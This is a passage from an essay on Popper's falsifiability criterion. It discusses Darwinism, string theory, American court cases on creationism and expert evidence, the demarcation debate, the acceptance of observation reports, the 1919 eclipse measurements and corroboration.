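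Lakatos's approach fits this history better. He complained that Marxists had explained the rise in workers' living standards, the revolution in Russia and the later conflict between Russia and China only after they happened, and that their programme had stopped predicting anything new. This criticism does not require showing that each explanation is untestable.

### Darwinism

Popper's remarks on evolution have caused more confusion than his remarks on any other example. In his 1974 autobiography he wrote that "Darwinism is not a testable scientific theory but a metaphysical research programme". As the TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CA211.1* points out, he was talking about natural selection, not evolution as a whole. He never doubted that living species descend from earlier ones, and in a 1980 letter to the *New Scientist* he insisted that historical sciences such as palaeontology make testable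 claims.

Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, explains that Popper used "metaphysical" to describe a speculative picture of the world that suggests to scientists which problems matter and what a solution would look like. Popper did not mean this word as an insult either. His example was bacteria that become adapted to penicillin. Natural selection leads biologists to look for random genetic variation among the bacteria and for a reason why some variants survive the drug. He thought no other theory was as helpful.

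Popper had two main reasons for denying that Darwinism was testable. First, it seemed to him to permit almost any outcome. If explorers found exactly three species of bacteria on Mars, a Darwinian would say that only these three had been well enough adapted to survive, and would say much the same if there were one species or none. Second, he thought it risked circularity. If biologists define the best-adapted organisms as those that survive, then "The best adapted survive" is true by definition. To avoid this, they need a way to recognise adaptation without first checking what survived, which Popper thought was difficult.

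The philosopher Michael Ruse replied in 1977 that Popper had left out the conditions under which Darwinians expect new species. He described a planet with varied, partly isolated habitats, where life is very old and shows genetic variation. If no new species had ever formed there, he argued, biologists would have to admit that part of their theory was wrong. Dolbeault answers that Ruse does not specify how varied, how isolated or how old, so a Darwinian could always say that the conditions had not been met.

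Ruse and Popper's former student John Watkins also accused Popper of contradicting himself, because he had said that Darwinism does make one prediction, that evolution is gradual. Dolbeault defends Popper by arguing that other theories, including Lamarck's, also predict gradual change, so observing it does not favour Darwin's. This is true, but a theory can be falsifiable even if its rivals make the same prediction. If an eye appeared complete in a single generation of an eyeless species, that would count against both Darwin's theory and Lamarck's. Dolbeault's better argument is that "gradual" is vague, which makes Darwin's theory less testable than theories in physics.

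In a 1978 article, Popper retracted his view that the theory of natural selection was almost a tautology. *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010) reprints the passage, in which he counts himself among "the culprits" who had held this view. He had been following eminent biologists, some of whom expressed the theory as the claim that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. A tautology explains nothing, yet the same biologists credited the theory with great explanatory power, so he concluded that something had gone wrong. He said he had changed his mind about the theory's testability, although he still thought severe tests were hard to find and still valued the theory as a research programme.

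Popper gave as his reason for the retraction that the theory of natural selection can be formulated so that it rules something out. If the theory is that everything in evolution results from natural selection in the struggle to survive, then the peacock's tail contradicts it, since the tail makes a peacock easier to catch and Darwin explained it by the preferences of peahens. This version is testable and false. Dolbeault infers that the retraction was narrow, because biologists today count such sexual selection as a form of natural selection, and he argues that Popper still regarded the theory as hardly testable on that broader definition.

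That underrates another part of the same passage, where Popper says we can sometimes watch natural selection happen. He mentions industrial melanism, the spread of dark moths in places blackened by soot. In 1953 the biologist Bernard Kettlewell released marked peppered moths in a polluted wood near Birmingham and recaptured 28 per cent of the dark ones (123 of 447) but only 13 per cent of the light ones (18 of 137). In an unpolluted wood in Dorset two years later, he recaptured a larger share of the light moths than of the dark ones. He had identified the better-adapted form by comparing the moths' colours with the trees before he counted the survivors, so the result was not true by definition.

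If the experiment had failed, though, biologists would probably have looked for another advantage of being dark before they gave up natural selection. So both of Popper's descriptions are partly true. Particular hypotheses about selection are testable, but biologists use the general idea to find such hypotheses and rarely put it to a decisive test.

Alonso Rodríguez (2012), in *A recepción da teoría darwiniana da evolución en K. R. Popper*, suggests that Popper questioned Darwin's theory because he wanted to deny scientific status to Marxism. Whatever his motive, Popper's doubts in 1974 were about the theory itself, not how biologists defended it.

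### String theory and the multiverse

String theory attempts to combine gravity with quantum mechanics by replacing point particles with tiny vibrating strings. Physicists could probably observe the strings directly only at energies near 10^19 gigaelectronvolts, nearly a million billion times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator yet built. The equations also seem to allow a vast number of possible universes with different particles and forces, and physicists often quote a figure of 10^500. Some cosmologists think that many of these exist and that ours is one region of a "multiverse".

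The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk attacked both ideas in *Nature* in December 2014. They were alarmed that some colleagues seemed willing to accept a theory for its elegance and explanatory power, without experimental tests. The physicist Sean Carroll, for example, had recently named falsifiability as a scientific idea ready for retirement. Ellis and Silk wanted supporters of any theory to say what evidence would persuade them to give it up. They held that a theory was not scientific if no evidence could do so.

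Another of their targets was Richard Dawid, a philosopher and former physicist, who had argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before they test it. He gave three:

- Physicists have searched hard for an alternative that does the same job, and have found none.
- The theory has turned out to explain things that its inventors did not design it to explain.
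- Earlier theories in particle physics that had these two features usually passed their tests when the tests became possible.

Dawid did not claim that these reasons could permanently replace experiment. With Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, he later proved that, under certain assumptions about probability, a failed search for alternatives raises the probability of a theory. It is unclear by how much, since physicists may have failed to find alternatives simply because the problem is very hard. Popper would have rejected the whole approach because the third reason is openly inductive. Someone who accepts induction can still worry that physicists developed the earlier theories with a steady supply of experiments, which string theory has not had.

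String theory may well be falsifiable by Popper's logical definition. If it implies how particles scatter at enormous energies, a report of a different pattern contradicts it, and his definition does not require that anyone be able to build an accelerator that could test this. Ellis and Silk's complaint is about practical testability and the rules physicists should follow while they have no tests. But "There are other universes" is a bare existence claim, and no observation of our own universe contradicts it.

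Multiverse theories may be easier to test when they include further assumptions. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg supposed that dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of space, varies from one universe to another. Observers can exist only where it is weak enough for galaxies to form, so he expected it to be small here but probably not zero. Astronomers found evidence of a small amount in 1998. Weinberg's prediction was risky, but it was about what a typical observer should expect to see. To make this exact, physicists need a way to weight the different universes, and they have not agreed on one.

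Physicists have continued to look for feasible tests of string theory. Cumrun Vafa and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that the theory does not allow dark energy to keep a constant positive value for ever. In March 2025 researchers using the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova observations they included, and physicists usually require 5 to claim a discovery. Other string theorists dispute the conjecture. If dark energy proved constant, string theorists could give up the conjecture and keep the theory, which is another example of Duhem's problem.

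Also in 2025, Matthew Baumgart and colleagues described a possible family of five related particles that no known version of string theory produces. If an accelerator revealed this family without the other particles needed to accommodate it, string theory would be in serious trouble, although a defender could hope to find a new version that allowed it. Failing to find the family would do little to support string theory, because most of its rivals don't predict one either. Such proposals answer Ellis and Silk's question, but have not yet produced a test that string theory has passed and its competitors have failed.

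### Falsifiability in American courts

Brush says in *Popper and Evolution* that Popper's criterion played a "small but significant role" in the dispute over teaching creationism in the early 1980s, and that opponents of evolution were still using it a decade later. They liked to quote Popper's description of Darwinism as metaphysical, while defenders of evolution used the same criterion against them.

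In 1981 Arkansas passed a law requiring public schools that taught evolution to give "balanced treatment" to what it called creation science. Judge William Overton struck the law down in January 1982, in *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, because it violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. As part of his reasoning, he decided that creation science was not science. Drawing on testimony from Ruse, he wrote that scientists are guided by natural law and use it to explain things, that they can test their claims against the world, that their conclusions are tentative, and that their theories are falsifiable.

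The list mixes the two kinds of complaint. Falsifiability is a logical property of a theory, while tentativeness depends on the people who hold it. Larry Laudan, who opposed creationism, argued soon afterwards that the judge had reached the right result for bad reasons. Creationists claimed that the Earth was only a few thousand years old and that one flood had laid down most of its fossils. These claims are testable, and geologists had tested and refuted them. By calling them untestable, the court spared creationists the much more damaging criticism that they were wrong. Supporters of the claims were dogmatic, but Laudan thought this irrelevant to whether the claims were testable.

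Ruse answered that this would not have helped the court. The American constitution forbids a state to teach religion but not bad science, so the judge had to decide whether creation science was religion. That explains why he needed a way to distinguish science from religion, but it does not show that falsifiability was the right one, since a religious claim about the age of the Earth can be as falsifiable as a geologist's.

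The Supreme Court took up the criterion in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their sons' birth defects, and the Court considered whether their expert witnesses could be heard. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that judges should consider whether an expert's theory can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong results, and how widely scientists accept it. He cited Popper for the first point. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by falsifiability and suspected that some other judges would be too.

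The philosopher Susan Haack has objected that Popper was a strange authority to choose, because judges need to know whether evidence is reliable and he denied that passing tests shows a theory to be reliable. The claim that Bendectin causes birth defects is also plainly falsifiable, so falsifiability could not have settled whether to admit the experts' testimony. When the case went back to a lower court in 1995, the judges excluded the testimony again, noting that the experts had developed their opinions for the lawsuit and had not published them in scientific journals. These facts about how the experts worked were more useful to the court than the logical form of the theory.

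### Should philosophers stop drawing the line?

Laudan generalised his objection in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983). He argued that any crank claim counts as scientific under Popper's criterion if someone can show it to be false. Flat-Earthers, builders of perpetual motion machines and people who expect the world to end on a particular date all qualify if they will name an observation that would change their minds. Grünbaum made the same point to Simply Charly, and his example was the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese.

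Astrology is an awkward example for Popper because he had dismissed it as too vague to test. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published an experiment in which astrologers received a person's birth chart and three personality profiles, one of which belonged to that person. They chose the right profile in 40 of 116 cases, or 34 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. If the experiment was fair, astrologers who say they can match charts to profiles are making a falsifiable claim that is false.

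Popper could accept all of this. He never said that a scientific theory had to be good, and by his definition the green-cheese theory is an empirical theory that turned out to be wrong. Someone who goes on defending it breaks his rules of method. But then the rules separate scientists from cranks, and the logical criterion contributes very little. This is a problem for the 1953 lecture, in which he said that he had wanted to distinguish science from pseudoscience and summed up his answer as falsifiability.

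Laudan thought that no other criterion would succeed either. A satisfactory one would have to give conditions that every science meets and nothing else does, and he doubted that activities as different as physics, geology and anthropology shared any such conditions. He called "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" "just hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us". He wanted people to ask instead whether a particular claim is well supported. Grünbaum agreed, and for this reason avoided calling psychoanalysis a pseudoscience.

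Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry collected replies in *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* (2013). Pigliucci accepts that no set of conditions fits every science and nothing else, but denies that a useful concept needs one. As Wittgenstein pointed out, there may be no feature common to all games, yet people use the word "game" without difficulty. Pigliucci proposes comparing fields by how much empirical support they have and how well developed their theories are. Particle physics scores highly on both and astrology on neither, while string theory is well developed but has little empirical support.

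Boudry argues that Laudan conflated distinguishing science from neighbouring pursuits such as history and philosophy, which Boudry thinks matters little, with distinguishing it from its imitations. Boudry compares the demand for an exact boundary to a Norse story in which Loki wagers his head and loses. Loki tells the winners that they may take his head but must not touch his neck, and he keeps both because nobody can say exactly where one ends and the other begins, even though everyone knows he has a head.

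This is a better reply to Laudan's demand for exact conditions than to his practical advice. If the evidence against astrology is good, one may ask what the word "pseudoscience" adds. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers an answer in the same volume. He calls a claim pseudoscientific if it concerns a matter that science deals with, is badly unreliable, and belongs to a doctrine whose leading supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge on the subject. The last condition is about what people do with the claim, so it excludes a chemist's honest mistake but includes astrology when astrologers present it as established knowledge, whether or not their claims are falsifiable.

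Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto argued in *Demarcation without Dogmas* (2022) that philosophers can keep the demarcation problem while dropping several traditional assumptions about it, including the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. That seems right, although it gives up much of the simplicity that made Popper's proposal attractive. A school board cannot examine every claim in a proposed textbook, and it can reasonably want to know whether the people behind the book habitually ignore their critics. To find out, it has to look at how they have responded to objections over years, because the potential falsifiers of their theory don't show this.

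## Accepting observation reports by decision

A potential falsifier refutes a theory only after scientists accept it. Someone has to look at a pointer or a photograph and report what is there, and other people have to decide whether to accept the report. In the fifth chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper concluded that no proof can justify their decision, and that science does not need one as long as anyone who doubts a report can test it.

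### Fries's trilemma

The German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries (1773–1843) had set out the problem a century earlier. Suppose a chemist reports that the liquid in a flask has turned blue, and a colleague asks why anyone should accept this. Fries saw three possible answers:

- Dogmatism: we accept the report without any justification.
- Infinite regress: we justify the report by another statement, which needs a further statement to justify it, and so on without end.
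- Psychologism: we justify the report by an experience, in this case the experience of seeing blue.

Fries chose the last. He thought perception gives us "immediate knowledge", which needs no justification itself and justifies the statements we use to express it. According to Popper, almost everyone who wanted to account for empirical knowledge had made the same choice, usually without exploring the problem as far as Fries had.

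Popper argued that every description goes beyond the experience that prompts it. In the statement "Here is a glass of water", the words "glass" and "water" refer to things that behave in regular ways. If the liquid catches fire when someone holds a match to it, it was not water, however it looked. The statement therefore has consequences for countless situations the speaker has not observed, and looking at the glass cannot verify it. Popper concluded that even this report is a hypothesis, though one much easier to test than a law of physics.

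A more cautious speaker might say only "I see that this table is white". Popper denied that this report is any more secure for the purpose of testing. Other people can check whether the table is white by looking at it, but to check what the speaker sees they have to investigate the speaker. This is true, but it does not answer the claim that people are less often wrong about how things look to them than about how things are. Popper's better point is that a chemist needs to know about the flask, so a report that is safe because it leaves out the flask is of little use for testing chemistry.

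### Protocol sentences

In the early 1930s Carnap and Neurath proposed that scientists test their claims against "protocol sentences", which record what an observer perceived. They wanted philosophers to compare sentences only with other sentences, not with experiences or facts. In Carnap's first version, protocol sentences describe the contents of immediate experience and need no confirmation. Popper thought this was still psychologism, restated as talk about sentences.

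Popper compared observation reports with proofs in logic. If someone doubts a proof, we break it into steps small enough for any trained person to check. We don't defend it by reporting "an acute feeling of conviction" we had while checking it. Popper wanted scientists to treat observation in the same way, by describing an experiment so that anyone who has learned the technique can repeat it. A critic who rejects the result then has to make a contrary claim and explain how to test it, rather than only describe his doubts.

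Neurath wanted a protocol sentence to include the observer's name and a word for perceiving. In his example, Otto records at 3.17 that at 3.15 he observed a table in the room. If such a sentence contradicts the accepted system, Neurath held, scientists may either change the system or delete the sentence. Popper called this a notable advance, but complained that Neurath "unwittingly throws empiricism overboard" by giving no rules for when to delete. Without rules, an astrologer could delete the record of every failed prediction.

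Carnap soon moved towards Popper's view. A memoir of Popper published by the British Academy (1997) describes intensive discussions among Popper, Carnap and Herbert Feigl in the Tyrol in the summer of 1932, after which Carnap presented some of Popper's unpublished ideas, crediting him. They still disagreed about which kind of statement tests should end with. Carnap recommended statements about perceptions, while Popper preferred statements about physical things because others can check them more easily.

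### Where testing stops

Popper held that scientists can test any basic statement by using a theory to deduce further basic statements from it. Someone who doubts that a glass contains water can cool it and see whether it freezes at 0°C. The thermometer reading is a new report, which they can check with a second thermometer. This process has no natural end, and logic does not require investigators to stop at any particular report. They stop when they are satisfied for the time being, normally at a report so easy to test that they are likely to agree about it. If they disagree, they carry on testing or start again. If they still cannot agree, Popper would say that the report did not concern an observable event. He thought that if scientists could no longer agree on any basic statements, language would have failed as a means of communication and science would soon be in ruins.

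Popper's solution to the trilemma was to accept a harmless version of each answer. The reports at which scientists stop testing are dogmas only in that nobody is defending them at the moment, since anyone may reopen the question. The regress is harmless because scientists are not trying to prove anything by it. They only need to be able to carry out another test if necessary, not to carry out infinitely many. Experience causes people to accept or reject reports, but Popper insisted that a basic statement cannot be justified by experience, "no more than by thumping the table".

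Popper compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper when they are firm enough to carry the building for now, not because they have reached solid ground. The comparison implies more than Popper's argument supports. Builders know that a pile is firm because the ground resists when they hammer it. If experience gives scientists no reason at all to accept a report, nothing in science corresponds to that resistance.

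Popper also required scientists to accept basic statements in the course of testing theories, not to collect them at random. He wrote that if someone ordered him to record what he was experiencing, he would not know whether to mention a bell ringing, a newsboy shouting, or his irritation at the noise. No collection of such records, however large, would add up to a science.

### Reproducible effects

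Popper required a reproducible effect to refute a theory. Scientists must describe that effect in a "falsifying hypothesis", a modest generalisation that has passed tests. One white bird glimpsed at dusk would not refute "All ravens are black", but the claim that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo would, because visitors can check it.

The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often someone has to reproduce such an effect. Popper answered that in some cases no one has to, because it is enough that people can test the claim. A visitor who arrives at the zoo and hears that the ravens have died can examine witnesses and documents and make up his mind.

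This seems circular, because scientists need accepted basic statements to test the falsifying hypothesis, and they need rules for accepting those statements too. Popper replied that the special requirement applies only to reports that would overthrow a well-tested theory, so the reports that support the falsifying hypothesis do not all have to meet it. This stops the regress, and it is sensible to demand more evidence before giving up a theory that has worked well. It also means that the standard for accepting a report depends partly on how much scientists value the theory it threatens.

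### The jury and the conventionalists

Popper used the jury to explain how a decision can follow rules without being a proof. Jurors answer a question of fact set by the law, such as whether the defendant took the money. The judge then deduces what follows from their verdict and the law. A lawyer can attack the judge's logic, because a judge has to give reasons, but jurors give none, so a lawyer can challenge their verdict only by showing that they did not follow the procedure. Popper regarded the jurors' beliefs as motives for the verdict, not as its justification. He pointed out that the same beliefs may lead to different verdicts, depending on whether the rules require a simple majority or a larger one.

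In Popper's jury analogy, the law corresponds to a scientific theory and the verdict to a basic statement. The analogy helps Popper because the procedure exists mainly to discover the truth, and the verdict may still be wrong. But anyone who designs such a procedure has to assume that witnesses and jurors are more likely to get things right under some conditions than others. Courts let jurors hear witnesses because they think testimony is a guide to what happened, and not merely a cause of verdicts.

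Popper's claim that he differed from the conventionalists by limiting agreement to singular reports rests on the same distinction between facts and laws. He accepted that choosing a theory is a practical act, but wanted severe tests to guide the choice, not simplicity. Suppose astronomers agree to adopt "All planets move in circles" and refuse to give it up. They have then decided in advance how to treat every future observation of Mars. If they agree only on three recorded positions of Mars, they have not decided what the fourth will be, and they may have to give up the law when they observe it. This difference is real, even though agreement about the fourth position would indirectly decide the fate of the law.

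### The eclipse of 1919

Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the edge of the Sun. If light is subject to gravity but space is not curved, the figure is half as large, 0.87 arcseconds, which astronomers called the Newtonian value. A third possibility was that light does not bend. To test these possibilities, astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse and compared the images with photographs of the same stars at night. The expected shifts were about a hundredth of a millimetre on the glass plates.

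Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions for the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Charles Davidson and Andrew Crommelin took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil, a small one with a 4-inch lens and a larger "astrographic" one with a wider field of view. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took another astrographic telescope to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) converts the published errors to the standard deviations used in the table. The last column gives the measurements of the surviving plates, which the Royal Greenwich Observatory published in 1979. Deflections are in arcseconds.

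| Telescope | Usable eclipse plates | Result in 1919 | Result in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52, no error given | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The 4-inch result is more than six standard deviations from the Newtonian value and only 1.3 from Einstein's. The Príncipe result also favours Einstein but is much weaker, at 1.6 standard deviations from the Newtonian value. *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020) explains why: Eddington took 16 plates under a cloudy sky, and the two usable ones showed only five stars.

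The astrographic telescope at Sobral went out of focus during the eclipse, probably because the Sun had heated its mirror. A change of focus may alter the magnification, which shifts the images of the stars, as gravity does. In principle astronomers can separate the two effects, because magnification shifts the images farthest from the centre most, while gravity has most effect on those nearest the Sun. But the images were so poor that Dyson's staff measured them in only one direction. When they worked out the magnification from these plates, they got a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value. When they assumed that the heat had blurred the images without changing the magnification, they got 1.52. They published both figures and discounted the plates.

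In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that discounting the Sobral measurements was unjustified, because they were about as consistent as the ones from Príncipe. They accused Eddington of bias. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that Earman and Glymour compared two different quantities. Their figure of 0.48 arcseconds for Sobral is the scatter among the results from individual plates. Their figure of 0.45 for Príncipe also allows for systematic errors, which push all the results in the same direction. The scatter at Príncipe was only 0.22. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also calculate that including the discounted plates would not have changed the conclusion.

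The charge of bias is also weak. Kennefick (2007) shows in *Not Only Because of Theory* that it was Dyson who rejected the plates, and that he doubted Einstein's theory. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) adds that Dyson consulted Davidson. Dyson's first draft averaged the two Sobral results and got 1.83, close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to combine a result that disagreed with the theory with one that agreed, "and so obtain still better agreement".

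Much of this fits Popper's account. Astronomers accepted the measured positions of the images on the plates, which anyone with access to the plates could check. The dispute was about what had happened to the telescope. The decision to discount the plates was provisional, and others could reopen it sixty years later. The bending of light was also a reproducible effect of the kind Popper required, and American astronomers confirmed it at an eclipse in Australia in 1922.

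The case also illustrates Lakatos's warning, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a theory may be true even though scientists have "falsified" it in Popper's sense. If the astrographic telescope had been the only one at Sobral and clouds had covered Príncipe completely, astronomers might have accepted a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds and rejected Einstein's prediction, even though the light's actual path would have been the same.

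The case is harder to reconcile with Popper's claim that experience never justifies a report. Dyson discounted the plates because blurred images are a poor guide to the positions of the stars, which implies that sharp ones are a better guide. Popper could call this another testable hypothesis, but scientists have to look at more images to test it. Even in 1979 many of the images were too irregular for a fully automatic machine, so someone had to centre them in the measuring instrument.

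### The charge of arbitrariness

If experience only prompts scientists to accept a report, critics ask why they should trust a refutation that depends on it. The objection runs as follows:

1. Scientists refute a theory by accepting a basic statement that contradicts it.
2. Experience may cause them to accept the statement, but gives them no reason to think it true.
3. Other statements cannot give them a reason either, because they have no reason to think those true.
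4. They therefore have no reason to think the basic statement true.
5. They have no more reason to think the theory false than to think the basic statement true.
6. They therefore have no reason to think the theory false.

When the English edition of Popper's book appeared in 1959, a reviewer in The Spectator observed that he did not explore whether, or in what sense, the decisions could be justified. Susan Haack found his position incredible. In a passage of *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) that Kelley Ross quotes in a review, she says that conventionalism is "obviously much less plausible" for observations than for theories. Someone looking at a white raven in good light does not feel free to choose its colour in the way a physicist may feel free to choose between two geometries.

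Thornton asks why scientists who accept basic statements by a free decision should not simply decide whether to accept the law itself. Popper can answer that deciding on the law would prevent them from learning anything from Mars's next position. That is a good answer for people who already think that reports of Mars's position are evidence about Mars, but it does not explain why they should think so.

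Popper's rules do make the decisions less arbitrary than the word "free" suggests. Suppose ten observers each toss a coin to decide whether a pointer has moved. They will all agree only about once in 512 trials, so Popper's rules would nearly always require them to go on testing. If ten people who look at the pointer agree almost every time, something other than chance must explain it, and the obvious explanation is that they can all see the pointer. But anyone who accepts this explanation has given up the second premise, because they are treating what people see as a reason to believe those people's reports.

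Popper had two grounds for that premise. The first is that logical relations hold only between statements, so an experience cannot imply a report. The second is that every report goes beyond the experience that prompts it, so a report may be false however vivid the experience was. Neither shows that experience gives no support at all, unless only proof counts as support. A. J. Ayer, the leading British defender of the Vienna Circle's ideas, made this point against Popper in 1974. He agreed that experience does not conclusively verify basic statements, but saw no reason why it should not give adequate grounds for accepting them.

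### Experience as a fallible reason

Popper's reply to Ayer nearly conceded this. *grices unpublications on rationality* (2015) quotes him as saying that our experiences may even be described as "inconclusive reasons". They are reasons because our observations are generally reliable, and inconclusive because we are fallible. According to the extracts in *Empiricism Revisited* (2012), Ayer also thought that a general way of recognising true basic statements would give us, in a sense, a way of recognising empirical truth. Popper rejected this further step, and he was right to, because even a complete and correct record of past observations would not show that a law is true.

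The concession removes the second premise, and the argument fails without that premise. The concession also contradicts the remark about thumping the table, because thumping a table is not generally a reliable way to find out what is on it.

Some of Popper's followers have tried to do without the concession. David Miller, one of his former research assistants, holds that scientists need no reasons for a report, conclusive or otherwise. If the report is true, the theory it contradicts is false, whether or not anyone can justify the report, and anyone who doubts it can test it. Miller is right about the logic. But when a law and a report contradict each other, scientists have to reject at least one, and on his view they have no more reason to think the report true than the law. The report is easier to check, but checking it only produces more reports of the same kind.

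John Watkins tried to give experience a role without relying on induction. He started from statements about how things look, such as "I see a silvery crescent against a dark background". This statement does not imply that the Moon is in the sky, but the hypothesis that it is, together with assumptions about light and eyesight, helps to explain what the observer sees. She can therefore accept this basic statement as the best explanation of her experience, and test it by working out what else she should see if it is true. Zahar (1989), in *John Watkins on the empirical basis and the corroboration of scientific theories*, calls the problem Watkins was tackling one of the most serious facing Popper's philosophy.

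Watkins's proposal explains how experience can bear on a report without proving it. But it creates a difficulty for followers of Popper, because it brings back the first-person statements that he had thought unsuitable for science. It also needs a reason to think that the best available explanation is likely to be true, and Popper did not allow that kind of inference for laws.

Alan Musgrave, another of Popper's former assistants, offers a simpler solution. He distinguishes between justifying a statement and justifying someone's believing it. Seeing a cup on the table does not prove that a cup is there, but it makes believing so reasonable unless there is a particular reason for doubt, such as bad light. Musgrave thus agrees with Popper that every report is fallible, but rejects his view that experience can only motivate us to accept a report. His position differs little from Ayer's, and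 seems the best one available to a follower of Popper.

Haack's own theory has a similar result. She compares knowledge to a crossword. Experience can support a belief the way a clue supports an entry, and other beliefs can support it the way crossing entries do. Dyson's treatment of the plates fits this well, since the images were bad and the 0.93 figure disagreed with those from the other telescopes.

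These answers all rely on the claim that perception is generally reliable, and a sceptic will ask how Popper could know that without induction. He could say only that it is another conjecture. Scientists can test parts of it, for example by measuring an observer's reaction times or checking whether a telescope is in focus, but every such test relies on someone's observations. So Popper has no answer to someone who doubts all observation at once. No one else has an answer that satisfies such a person either, so it would be unreasonable to reject Popper's account of science for that reason alone.

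Even if experience gives scientists fallible reasons, they still have to decide how much checking is enough. Dyson announced in November 1919 that the plates confirmed Einstein's prediction, but he wanted the result repeated at the 1922 eclipse before he considered the question settled. Another astronomer could reasonably have been satisfied sooner, or have waited for a third eclipse.

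## Corroboration instead of verification

Scientists who accept a report that contradicts a theory have a reason to reject the theory, but it is less clear what they may conclude from reports that agree with it. In Popper's view, the eclipse photographs of 1919 corroborated Einstein's theory, which means only that the theory had stood up to a severe test. Many people would say that the photographs verified the theory, confirmed it, or at least made it more probable, but Popper avoided all three expressions.

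Popper's German term for corroboration was *Bewährung*, which suggests proving one's worth under trial. He wanted a neutral word so that he could ask whether the degree to which a theory has stood up to tests is a probability, instead of assuming that it is. Carnap translated the term as "degree of confirmation". In about 1939 Popper wrote to him to propose "corroboration", but Carnap declined, and Popper went along with "confirmation" for some years because he thought that words did not matter. He changed his mind when Carnap and others started to treat "degree of confirmation" as another name for probability.

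### A report on past tests

People who call a theory verified often admit that no number of successful predictions proves it, but they think this caution is unnecessary. They argue that old experiments never suddenly start giving new results, and that when a theory fails, it fails in a new experiment and usually remains a good approximation wherever it worked before. Popper thought this argument was partly right and shared its faith in regularities, but he considered that faith metaphysical.

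If the sun did not rise tomorrow, physicists would look for new laws that explained both the missing sunrise and all the earlier ones, rather than say that the laws of nature had changed. Popper concluded that constancy is part of what scientists mean by a law of nature, not a fact they have discovered about laws. Constancy is therefore a convention, and a harmless one. It guarantees that any laws of nature are constant, but not that any exist or that today's physics contains them.

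A statement about corroboration describes a logical relation between a theory and the basic statements that scientists have accepted up to some date, taking into account how severe the tests were, so it must include that date. For example, it is still correct to say that Newton's theory was extremely well corroborated by 1850. Truth doesn't depend on a date in this way, which is why we can say that a theory has hardly been corroborated so far, but not that it has hardly been true so far.

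A statement that a theory is corroborated sums up past tests, so it implies nothing about future ones. Popper thought this was its advantage over the claim that a theory is probable. If "Schrödinger's theory is probable" means that the theory is likely to go on passing tests, the claim goes beyond all the test reports to date, and trying to justify it leads back to Hume's problem of induction.

Popper did not measure corroboration by counting favourable cases. People have seen black crows far more often than Robert Millikan measured the charge on the electron, yet Popper judged Millikan's figure better corroborated than "All crows are black", because an exact figure can turn out wrong in many more ways. For the same reason, he gave no credit to palmists whose predictions are so vague that they would probably come true anyway. He thought a theory's first few successes count for much more than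 later ones of the same kind, and that a success in a new field may count for a great deal.

He also held that new results can turn a positive appraisal into a negative one, but not the reverse, because scientists generally treat a well-tested refutation as final. This is hard to reconcile with his view that anyone may challenge an accepted report. If physicists withdraw the report that refuted a theory, they must be able to restore the theory's standing.

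Popper insisted that evidence corroborates a theory only if it comes from sincere attempts to refute it, and he admitted that nobody can express sincerity in a formula. The requirement looks like a lapse into psychology. Eddington hoped that Einstein was right and Dyson doubted it, but the stars would have left the same images on the plates whoever had exposed them. The requirement is useful because it excludes evidence that someone has picked for being favourable. Popper noted that nothing is easier than to select statistics that suit a hypothesis. Others can check how people gathered the evidence without knowing what anyone hoped for.

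### Content against probability

Reichenbach wanted to give theories the same kind of probability as throws of a die, based on how often something happens. Popper tried several ways of doing this. The obvious way is to use the proportion of a theory's tests that turn out in its favour. But then a theory that fails every second test has a probability of one half, when it ought to count as refuted.

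His main argument applies to any kind of probability. A statement can never be more probable than something it implies. If the probability of rain in London tomorrow is 0.5, the probability of rain in both London and Paris is at most 0.5, and probably less. In the same way, the law that all planets move in circles implies the law that they all move in ellipses, so it cannot be the more probable of the two, whatever the evidence, even though it has more empirical content.

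Someone who wanted only high probability would therefore prefer the law about ellipses to the law about circles, and "Planets move somehow or other" to both. The best choice would be a tautology, which has a probability of 1. Popper concluded that scientists want theories with high content that have stood up to tests, and that they have to accept the low probability that comes with high content.

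Popper criticised the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* (1921) treats the support for a generalisation as a probability. Keynes saw that a generalisation becomes more probable when its scope is narrower, but he also wanted its favourable instances to be as varied as possible. Popper pointed out that these demands usually conflict, because a law with instances in very different fields normally has a wide scope. Keynes also thought it irrelevant whether a scientist proposed a hypothesis before or after examining the cases that support it, and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Popper replied that on this view it is hard to see why anyone should go beyond the observation reports, and that it amounts to the rule "Always choose the hypothesis which is most *ad hoc*!"

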